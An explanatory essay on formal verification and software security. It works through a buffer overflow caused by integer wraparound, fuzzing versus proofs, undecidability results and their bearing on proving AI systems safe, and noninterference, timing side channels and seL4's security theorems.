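# The limits and costs of proving software secure, and what they imply for AI systems

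## What it means to prove that a program is secure

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Programmers usually check software by running it on examples. A proof is instead based on the program's text, so it can cover inputs that nobody will ever try, much as a proof in geometry can cover every triangle.

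The practice goes back to 1967, when Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a machine could check. Robin Milner's LCF followed in the 1970s, and their successors include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. All of these are proof assistants, software that checks proofs people write in it. For most of this history only a small group of specialists used the method, because it took what *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls "crushing labor".

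Security is a large part of the appeal of proof. A defender has to find every mistake in a program because an attacker needs only one, often in code that ordinary use never reaches. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, make up about 70% of security vulnerabilities according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and a proof can rule them out for every input.

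AI systems have recently begun to write proofs about software, which changes how much work those proofs take. Some researchers also hope to prove things about AI systems themselves, but critics say the record of ordinary software makes this implausible. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what a proof about software contains.

### Program, specification, model and proof checker

A proof about software involves a program, a specification, a model and a proof checker. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. The model is a mathematical description of the language, processor or environment in which the proof takes place. The proof checker is the small core of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step.

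Suppose a program receives data over a network and stores it in a 16-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The sender chooses `offset`, the position in the buffer where writing starts, and `n`, the number of bytes to write. The program checks that the data will fit and then copies it one byte at a time.

```
if offset + n <= 16:
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        buffer[offset + i] = next_input_byte()
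        i = i + 1
```

The buffer's positions run from 0 to 15. Anything the program writes past position 15 overwrites whatever is next in memory, and attackers have long used such overruns to take control of programs.

A specification for code like this usually has two parts. The precondition states what must hold before the code runs, which here is that the buffer has 16 bytes the program may write. The postcondition states what must hold afterwards, which here is that no byte outside the buffer has changed. If a caller breaks the precondition, for example by passing a ten-byte buffer, the theorem gives no assurance.

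The loop is the awkward part, since `n` could be anything and a proof cannot step through the passes one at a time. The standard tool is an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For this loop the invariant is that `i` is at most `n` and no byte outside the buffer has changed. For the model, let `offset`, `n` and `i` be ordinary whole numbers, zero or above, with no upper limit. The proof then takes a few lines:

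1. Before the first pass `i` is 0 and the program has written nothing, so the invariant holds.
2. During a pass `i` is less than `n`, so `offset + i` is less than `offset + n`, which the check has limited to 16. The write therefore lands somewhere from 0 to 15, inside the buffer. Afterwards `i` has grown by one and is still at most `n`.
3. When the loop ends the invariant still holds, so no byte outside the buffer has changed. If the check fails, the program writes nothing and the postcondition holds trivially.

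In this model the check is provably sufficient, for every `offset` and every `n`.

In practice, a proof assistant would check the proof, and the reader would want some reason to trust that software. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two designs. One, used by Rocq, stores the whole proof in its lowest-level form, so that a sceptic can write a small independent program to recheck it. The other, which Isabelle inherited from LCF, stores no proof. It treats "theorem" as a protected data type that only the axioms and rules of inference can create, so anything of that type must have come from a valid derivation. In both designs, only a small piece of code has to be trusted, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. An AI prover, an AI system that writes proofs for a proof checker to accept or reject, can therefore be useful even if it is unreliable, because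 the checker rejects its bad attempts.

### The same program on a 32-bit machine

A 32-bit machine holds numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. When a sum exceeds the maximum, the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 2³² (4,294,967,296). This is called wraparound, and it works like a car's odometer rolling over.

Suppose an attacker sends `offset` = 8 and `n` = 4,294,967,292. The true sum is 4,294,967,300, but the machine computes 4. Since 4 is at most 16, the check passes and the loop starts writing at position 8. The ninth byte goes to position 16, outside the buffer, and the loop keeps writing.

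The proof contained no error. It used the fact that if `i` is less than `n`, then `offset + i` is less than `offset + n`, which is always true for whole numbers but not for 32-bit arithmetic. At the ninth byte, `i` is 8, and on the machine the left side of that inequality is 16 and the right side is 4. The theorem was about a model in which numbers have no upper limit, but the program runs on a machine where numbers wrap around when they get too large. If the model had included wraparound, the person writing the proof would have got stuck at this step, which is how verification finds bugs.

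The repair is to rearrange the check so that no sum can wrap:

```
if offset <= 16 and n <= 16 - offset:
```

Here the program subtracts only after confirming that `offset` is at most 16, so the result lies between 0 and 16 and the machine computes it exactly. If `n` is no larger than that result, the true sum `offset + n` is at most 16. Every later sum `offset + i` is smaller, so none of them wraps, and the original proof holds in the 32-bit model. The check now rejects the attacker's numbers, because 4,294,967,292 is more than 8. Without the first half of the check, an `offset` of 20 would make `16 - offset` wrap to 4,294,967,292, and almost any `n` would pass. *CWE-190*, a guide to this kind of flaw, gives the general rule of validating ranges before doing the arithmetic.

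The example is artificial, but the mistake is common. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public catalogue of types of software flaw, links 4,648 recorded vulnerabilities to integer overflow or wraparound. One of these, which GCVE published in October 2026, affected llama.cpp, a program for running AI models. An attacker could craft a model file whose stated dimensions, when multiplied, wrapped around to zero. The file would then pass the size check, and the program would access memory out of bounds.

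Careful modellers include integer wraparound in their models. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions of the standard Python interpreter from C into Lean. In one published sample, the Lean translation uses addition and subtraction operators that wrap past 2⁶⁴ as C's do. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. These tests cannot prove that a translation is exact, but they catch gross errors with little effort.

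Without care, a formal description of a program can fail to match its code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. One description of a voting procedure kept old votes that the real program would have overwritten. A proof checker would still accept a valid proof about that description, because it only checks whether the theorem follows from the definitions.

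Specifications can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus retell a case in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, including 51. A badly chosen assumption can also make the faulty buffer program provably safe. The original code can be proved safe on a 32-bit machine if the specification adds the precondition that the true sum of `offset` and `n` is at most 16, but an attacker does not have to respect that precondition.

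### Proofs compared with tests and fuzzing

Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formal verification makes "for all" claims, while testing makes "exists" claims. A failing test shows that a bad input exists, but a passing test covers only the input someone tried.

The original buffer program has a fault, yet it would pass a test of every `offset` and every `n` from 0 to 1,000, which is more than a million runs. Testing all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers would take close to 600 years at a billion runs a second. The proof of the corrected version covers every pair in a few lines.

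Fuzzing, or testing a program with very many automatically generated inputs, does better than a patient human tester. But a fuzzer that picked the two numbers uniformly at random would hit a pair that fools the original check only about once in 250 million runs. Practical fuzzers improve on this by favouring extreme values, and they find many bugs of this kind, but they cannot provide assurance about the inputs they skip. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) observe in *BP* that fuzzing gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state it did not visit during the fuzzing. They judge the chance of this assumption holding to be vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

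Evidence from heavily fuzzed software supports them. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, fuzzes widely used open-source programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its Mythos Preview model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these programs. The model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades and a handful of more severe ones.

A fuzz test can also be the starting point for a proof. The test already feeds arbitrary bytes to a library and checks for failures, so the natural theorem is that no input causes a failure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such work with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These proofs cover far more inputs than any fuzzer could try, but they have limits.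 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees hold at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

### From "it does not crash" to "it is secure"

Keles complains that people now call software "formally verified" without saying which property was proved, and wants them to say "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead. These properties vary widely in strength.

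The absence of crashes, meaning that the program never halts abruptly, is near the bottom of the ranking. Memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, is a stronger property in the cases that matter to an attacker. If the buffer program had no check at all, a call with `offset` 8 and `n` 9 would write one byte past the end, which might change a neighbouring variable without stopping the program. The ranking is rough, since a memory-safe program can still halt on a division by zero. Verifiers often prove the two properties together, and the theorems about the 123 libraries cover crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers leave in the code).

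A program that ignores its input and does nothing is memory-safe. Functional correctness rules out such a program by requiring it to do what its specification describes on every permitted input. For the buffer, this would mean that positions `offset` to `offset + n - 1` hold the incoming bytes in order, that every other position keeps its old contents, and that the program refuses any request that does not fit. Violations of functional correctness are hard to find automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuzzer can detect a crash, but it can't detect a wrong answer unless someone has supplied the right one. Functional correctness also implies weaker properties.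 The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, point out that the proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common classes of error.

Even a functionally correct program can be insecure, because its specification may allow insecure behaviour. Suppose a server replies to each message by sending back the whole buffer. One user sends a 16-byte password. The next user sends a single byte, which is written at offset 0, and receives that byte followed by the last 15 bytes of the password. The copying code met its specification, which required it to leave the other positions unchanged. Ruling out this leak requires proving a property about who can learn what, such as noninterference, which means that secret data does not affect what an unauthorised observer sees.

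Any such property needs a description of the attacker. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure". A secure system might be one that withstands the attacks people actually make on it over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack open to someone with specified powers of computation and observation. Proofs deliver security in the third sense, but Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean secure against all possible attacks.

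### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that a proof relies on but does not itself show to be correct: the specification, the model, the proof checker and the hardware. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* says that users of software translated by a verified compiler need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The buffer example suggests that this list is too short. Its specification was sensible and any checker would have accepted its proof, but the program was still open to attack because the model of arithmetic was wrong.

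Real trusted bases are larger and more mundane. The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the good behaviour of devices that can write directly to memory. The document treats an error in the proof checker as unlikely and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

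Sometimes the flaw is in the software that runs the verified program. In 2026 a researcher ran fuzzers 105 million times on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the verified code, but it does report a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code underneath every Lean program. The overflow happened because the runtime reserved 24 + `n` bytes to store `n` bytes, and when `n` was the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23.

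Hardware can undo a bounds check as well. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a two-line program that reads an array only after confirming that the position is in range. In an obvious model of the processor, the program provably touches only the parts of the cache (the processor's fast temporary memory) that belong to its own variables. The Spectre attack, public since January 2018, showed that this doesn't hold on many real processors, which perform the read before they finish the check, then discard the result but leave traces in the cache. These traces create a side channel, a leak through something the model omits, such as running time or cache use.

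Verifiers can shrink the trusted base, for example by proving theorems about the compiled machine code, so that a bug in the compiler no longer matters. Leip (2026) gives this as a reason for working at that level in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, along with being able to handle programs from many different languages using one model. Keles agrees that it helps but thinks the remaining trusted base is still huge, since the descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process both need checking by other means. A proof leaves far fewer places to look for faults, but some of the trusted base always remains, because the proof is about a mathematical object and somebody has to judge whether the physical machine resembles it.

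### The argument against proofs about AI systems

People who doubt that anyone will prove AI systems safe cite both the effort proofs require and the limits of what they establish. The usual reference point for effort is seL4, whose proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that the effort grows with the square of the code's length, so ten times the code would need a hundred times the work. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. The doubters also point out that a proof doesn't establish that its specification and model are right. A postcondition for copying bytes into a buffer fits in a sentence, but nobody has written one that specifies when an AI system's answer is harmless.

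Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Small programs have cost person-decades of expert work to prove.
2. The cost of a proof rises with the size of the program.
3. A proof covers only what someone has specified and modelled.
4. AI systems are far larger than those programs, and they lack specifications.
5. Therefore, proofs about AI systems are implausible.

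## What no method can decide about programs

A well-known theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop, and the same holds for memory safety. These results don't rule out proving a particular program secure, because they apply only to procedures that have to handle every program.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops when run on it. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program halts on that input. No such procedure exists under any of the usual mathematical definitions of a computer with unlimited memory.

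Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the standard proof in a paragraph. Suppose somebody has written the procedure and called it `halts`. Then anyone can write this program, which takes the text of a program `p` as its input:

```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `q` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(q, q)` returns yes and stops if `halts(q, q)` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

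Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually cite as the source. Turing showed that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a theorem-proving program through a proof of the theorem, and believed this was the first time a machine had checked that a problem is not solvable by machine.

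### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to almost everything about what a program computes. Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list. The modern version is about the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If a property holds for the functions of some programs but not others, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it holds.

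So no procedure can recognise all the programs that square their input, but one can easily recognise all the programs with fewer than 100 lines, because line count is a property of a program's text, not of the function it computes.

Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover memory safety, because it applies only to properties of the function a program computes. Two programs can compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, even though one of them writes past the end of a buffer. Showing that memory safety is undecidable therefore requires a separate proof.

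### Why no procedure decides memory safety

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another problem that has no solution. Take any program P and input x, and build a new program Q:

```
def Q():
    buffer = 16 bytes
    simulate(P, x)
    buffer[16] = 0
```

The simulator runs P's instructions one at a time, keeps P's data in its own storage, and checks every access, so nothing P does can make Q access memory it should not. Q's last line, which runs only if the simulation ends, writes just past the end of the buffer. Q is therefore memory-safe exactly when P never halts on x.

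A procedure that could decide memory safety for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Given a program P, we could write a program Q that safely simulates P and then, on its last line, writes past the end of an array. Q is memory-safe exactly when P never stops, so we could find out whether P stops by checking Q, without running either program. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so none can decide memory safety for every program. The same argument covers leaks of secret data if Q's last line instead sends a password to a stranger.

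No procedure can identify every safe program, although one can identify every unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until the bad write occurs.

### One program at a time

Alfonseca and colleagues used a reduction like this one to argue that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER answers that the system's designers could build it not to.

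Rice wrote in 1953, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The proof for the corrected buffer program in the previous section is an example.

Undecidability can't apply to a single program. For any one program, either the procedure that always prints "safe" or the procedure that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Knowing which one is right takes a proof, and the proof can be very hard to find even when the program is short. Consider a program that searches for whole numbers violating Fermat's Last Theorem and writes outside its buffer if it finds any. It would fit in about ten lines, and it is memory-safe, but proving that requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

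In a 2011 editorial in Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi argued that most real programs that terminate do so for rather simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. This seems right for ordinary software, and it explains why verification tools work as often as they do. But it is an observation about human programmers, and it may not hold for code that nobody designed to be understood.

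### How tools live with undecidability

Many automatic tools are allowed to answer "unknown". That makes the problem solvable, since a tool could give that answer every time, and engineers try to make it rare. Vardi's example was Terminator, a tool for proving that programs terminate, which found subtle errors in Microsoft software.

Termination provers look for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't fall below zero. For the buffer loop, the quantity is `n - i`, the number of bytes left to copy. It is less obvious for a loop that runs while `x` and `y` are both positive, where each pass either takes 1 from `x` and adds 5 to `y`, or takes 1 from `y`. Neither variable falls every time, but 6`x` + `y` always falls by 1. If a tool can't find such a quantity, it stops without an answer, though one may still exist.

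An annual competition, SV-COMP, tests how well automatic tools verify programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. A correct proof that a program satisfies the property earns two points, finding a real violation earns one, and wrong answers lose points. In the published results (SV-COMP, 2026), Symbiotic won the memory-safety category with 4,738 of 6,529 points. The runner-up, CPAchecker, got full marks on the 3,271 memory-safety tasks from Juliet, a collection of small artificial test programs, but only 131 of 406 points on programs that use arrays heavily. In another category, tools must determine whether a program can ever call a designated function, the question that CSER's reduction shows to be undecidable. CPAchecker won that category with 12,866 of 23,331 points.

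Compilers for many languages reject some safe programs. A type checker will typically refuse a program that adds a number to a list, even if the addition is in a branch that never runs. Programmers put up with this because they can usually rewrite the code in a form the checker accepts. Whether a program passes is then decidable from its text.

Other tools leave the hard part, finding an invariant, to the user. They then try to check the invariant and derive the desired property from it. With a proof assistant, the user can supply every step of the proof. Checking a complete proof is decidable, but searching for one isn't guaranteed to succeed, and an AI prover takes over that search.

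### What Gödel's theorem adds

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about proofs. It applies to any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose theorems a machine can list. In every such system, some sentence can be neither proved nor disproved (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

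The reduction above leads to a version for software. Suppose a proof assistant's logic proves only true statements and can prove the safety of every memory-safe program. One could then determine whether any Q is safe by alternating between two searches. The first would go through all possible proofs, shortest first, looking for a proof that Q is safe, and the second would run Q and watch for the bad write. One of them would have to succeed, which would decide whether Q is safe and hence whether P halts. Since that is impossible, there must be a memory-safe program that the proof assistant cannot prove safe. A new axiom could make that program's safety provable, but the same argument would then produce another program that the proof assistant cannot prove safe.

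Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Anyone who relies on a proof assistant must therefore trust that its logic is consistent, so the logic is part of the trusted base. Most of mathematics carries the same risk, which is small compared with the risk of a wrong specification.

People usually misuse Gödel by concluding that a particular statement has no proof because some true statements have none. CSER compares this to doubting Pythagoras' theorem because no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is more careful and grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment. Its stronger claim is that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. That is true, but it is again a claim about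 all such systems. A particular system could be designed to install a new version only after a proof checker accepted a proof that the version kept the property. The system would reject some harmless changes, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a loss of generality. The theorem doesn't settle whether that loss would matter in practice, and the question remains open.

### Finite machines

These proofs all assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. Within 2ᴹ steps, a program running on it without further input must either halt or return to an earlier state, and if it returns it will loop forever. If an attacker can supply input along the way, each state may have several successors, but the number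 of states to search is still finite. So halting and memory safety are both decidable for a real machine.

This helps little in practice. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which allows 2 to the power of 8 billion states, a number about 2.4 billion digits long. Melo and colleagues say the checking computer would have to be much larger than the one it checks. For a program without input, time is a worse problem than memory. A checker can run two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and if the program loops, both will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This needs only about twice the memory but could take an enormous number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita classes the finite problem as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. Known methods for such problems take exponential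 time in the worst case.

Each extra bit doubles the number of states a program can be in. A program with just ten 32-bit variables has about 10⁹⁶ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no tool can check them one by one. Verification researchers call this growth state explosion.

Abstraction avoids this by grouping states together. A tool might keep only the range of each variable instead of its exact value. After the corrected check in the buffer program, `offset <= 16 and n <= 16 - offset`, the tool would record that `offset` and `n` are each between 0 and 16. These two ranges cover every pair of values that passes the check. For the result to count as a proof, the grouped version has to include everything the real program can do, but it may include more. Here, the ranges allow `offset` to be 16 while `i` is 15, which would mean a write at position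 31, so the tool raises a false alarm. The alarm goes away if the tool also records that `offset + n` is at most 16, and much of the skill in building these tools lies in choosing which facts to record.

Induction avoids enumeration. The loop proof in the previous section dealt with one arbitrary pass, so its length did not depend on the number of passes or states, and it would work equally well for a buffer of any size. However, undecidability returns for statements about finite structures of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, although induction can still prove particular ones.

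### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

A recent theorem applies the halting argument to AI systems that act as verifiers. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Everything depends on what these words mean:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always say "don't know".
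- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe. They might have a proof, or good test results, or neither.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The problem in the simplest case is to say whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that asks A about itself (a standard trick gives a program access to its own text):

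```
def G():
    if A(G) == "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. If A is safe, it never gives that answer, so G stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer. Because a human can solve an instance that A cannot, A is not an AGI.

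The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. It constructs a program that takes another program and a log of a run of A. If the log is a genuine record of A approving the other program, the constructed program runs that program and returns a different output. Given its own text and a genuine log of A approving it, the constructed program would have to return an output different from its own. This is impossible, so no such log can exist.

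Limiting memory does not avoid the problem either. For any time limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but a safe A must run for almost T steps before it can report this. Other versions of the result apply to deciding whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, and to systems that only have to give roughly accurate probabilities.

Panigrahy and Sharan changed "safe" to "accurate" and "AGI" to "human-level reasoning" in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the version of their paper published at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. The new words fit better. In the original sense, a system that helps someone build a weapon is "safe" if everything it says is true, and so is a system that never answers anything.

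The definition of general intelligence is also very demanding, since a single unsolved instance disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their instance is tailored to A, so a different system could output that G stops without contradicting itself, although a similar program could be built for that system too.

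A person would also fail on a program designed to contradict them. Imagine a program that asks Alice whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. Alice can't correctly say yes, but a machine that trusts her can. In the theorem, humans can answer a question that the AI system can't because the program consults the system and not them. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do things no machine can.

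The theorem does not rule out a proof that A is safe. It assumes that A never makes a false claim, and it still applies when people assume this because somebody has proved it. An AI prover that reports a theorem only when a sound proof checker has accepted the proof is safe in this sense, but the restriction means it sometimes has nothing to report.

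## Stating the security property

A proof checker accepts a valid proof of any statement, so someone has to write a statement that defines "secure". Correctness is often easier to state. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input. Whether a program is secure also depends on who uses it and what they are entitled to see or change. A file server that shows every document to every visitor suits a public library, but in a hospital the same code would expose patients' records.

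In *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, Klein and colleagues note that "secure" would first need a formal definition, and that the right one depends on the application. They therefore don't call their verified kernel secure for all purposes.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A verifier can state memory safety once and reuse the statement for thousands of programs, but the rule about voters has to come from somebody who knows how the election works.

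### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means nobody changes information without the authority to write it, and confidentiality means nobody learns information without the authority to read it. Both definitions need a policy, which lists who may do what to which data.

Integrity is the easier property to state. It requires that whenever a step in a run changes memory, the policy allows whoever was running to make that change. Comparing memory before and after each step shows what changed, and one forbidden change in one run is enough to establish a violation.

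A useful definition of confidentiality has to cover whatever an observer can work out, however the information got there. A similar rule that forbids reads of certain memory would miss information that travels indirectly. For example, a user who tries to create a file called `merger-plan` and gets the error "name already taken" learns that somebody else has a file with that name, without reading any of that person's data. The rule would also miss the leak in the first section, where the server sent each user the leftovers of the previous user's password. The server was entitled to read its own buffer, and the user only read a reply.

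### Comparing two runs

Noninterference does this by asking what would have happened if the secret had been different. Write s ~ t when the states s and t look the same to the observer. The property is then:

> For all starting states s and t and every number of steps n, if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′ for every state s′ that the system can reach from s in n steps and every state t′ that it can reach from t in n steps.

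In the server example, let s and t be two states that differ only in the password left in the buffer. The next user can't see the buffer, so s ~ t. That user then sends one byte and gets back 15 bytes of the old password. The replies from s and t differ, so the server violates noninterference.

No single run could have shown this. Suppose the user sends one byte and receives it back with 15 more. A harmless server that attaches the same 15 bytes to every reply could produce that run. You see the leak only when you compare the run with another that started from a different password. A tester therefore needs at least two runs to find a violation, and anyone writing a proof has to reason about two copies of the program at once.

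The proof can still proceed one step at a time, much as the loop proof did with its invariant. If a single step always takes any two states that look the same to two states that also look the same, then any number of steps will too.

### How refinement can introduce a leak

Verifiers often prove security properties of an abstract specification, because it is much simpler than the code. They then prove that the code refines the specification, meaning that the specification permits every run of the code. This works for integrity, because if no run the specification permits makes an unauthorised change, no run of the code does either.

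Refining a specification into code can break confidentiality. Suppose a specification permits a server to reply with any letter, and confidentiality requires only that the set of possible replies be the same whatever the secret is. The specification meets this requirement because the set is always A to Z. A programmer then writes code that replies with the first letter of the password. The code refines the specification because its reply is a letter, but it reveals part of the password.

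The formula above is stricter because it requires *every* run from the two states to look the same. The "any letter" specification doesn't satisfy it, since even two runs from one state can show different letters. If all of the specification's runs look alike, so do the runs that the code keeps. But the specification then can't leave open any choice that the observer would notice.

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues found several cases where the seL4 kernel's visible behaviour depended on details the abstract specification had left out. They had to add those details to the specification and then repair the earlier proofs about it.

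### A password check that leaks through time

Consider a program that compares an eight-letter guess with an eight-letter password, both in lower case:

```
i = 0
while i < 8:
    if guess[i] != password[i]:
        return "wrong"
    i = i + 1
return "right"
```

The program is functionally correct because it returns "right" exactly when the guess matches. An attacker who sees only the replies may have to try nearly all of the 26⁸ possible passwords, about 209 billion.

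An attacker who can time the program's responses precisely needs far fewer guesses. The program stops at the first wrong letter, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer than the others. Trying each letter in first place reveals the correct one in at most 26 guesses. The attacker then keeps that letter and repeats the process for each remaining place, finding the whole password in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. On a real network the timings are noisy, so the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times and average the results, but the total would still be far below 209 billion.

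Plain noninterference forbids any working password check, because the reply, "right" or "wrong", depends on the password. The usual fix is to permit the reply and forbid any other leak about the password. For each guess, the specification compares only passwords that would get the same reply, and requires the program's runs on them to look the same to an observer.

The guess `aaaaaaaa` gets the reply "wrong" whether the password is `quagmire` or `aardvark`, but the program makes one comparison for `quagmire` and three for `aardvark`. If the observer sees only replies, the two runs look identical, and one can prove that the program leaks nothing beyond the reply. If the observer also sees the running time, the runs differ and the proof fails. Whether the program is secure therefore depends on the definition of "looks the same". Running time is a side channel here because the weaker model,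 in which the observer sees only replies, leaves it out.

The standard defence is constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets:

```
diff = 0
i = 0
while i < 8:
    diff = diff | (guess[i] ^ password[i])
    i = i + 1
return diff == 0
```

The `^` operation gives zero only when the two letters are equal, and `|` preserves any difference. The loop always runs eight times. The name "constant-time" is a little misleading, because such code may still take longer on a longer message if the length is public.

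Programmers who write such code follow two main rules: a secret must not affect which branch the program takes or which memory address it uses. Addresses matter because data already in the cache arrives faster. A verifier can build these rules into noninterference by giving the observer a list of every branch and address, then proving that runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same list.

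A compiler could undo this work by adding an early exit once `diff` is nonzero, since `diff` then stays nonzero and the result is the same. This is another case of the refinement problem, because the compiler preserves what the program computes but may not preserve its running time, which is where the leak occurs. It is therefore safer to prove the property about the compiled code, but the Spectre attack showed that even then a processor can leak data through steps it later discards.

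### What seL4's integrity theorem covers

Programs running on seL4 can use memory and other resources only through capabilities, which are tokens that each name an object and carry particular rights over it. A real system may have hundreds of thousands of them. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues summarise these capabilities in a policy that groups programs and data into components and lists the rights each component has over the others.

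The integrity theorem is that a kernel call changes memory and the kernel's own records only in ways the policy allows for the calling program. A companion theorem, authority confinement, is that no kernel call gives a program more authority than the policy allows. Without this second theorem, a program might acquire the right to write somewhere and then write there legally.

The theorems apply only to sensible policies. Such a policy can't give a program full control over another component, because separating the two would then be pointless. It also has to treat two components as one if either can send capabilities to the other.

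Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The router inside it is a complete copy of Linux, far too large to verify with the methods of the time. The integrity theorem limits what the router can change, and nobody has to examine the Linux code to apply it. But the device also has a small manager that restarts the router and connects it to the chosen network. Because the manager needs access to both networks, no reasonable policy can restrain it, and somebody has to verify its code separately.

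### What the information-flow theorem covers

Two years later, Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The system is divided into partitions, each a group of programs and their data, and a policy defines which partitions may send information to which others. They proved that a partition's contents after any number of steps depend only on the scheduler and on the partitions that may send information to it, directly or through intermediaries.

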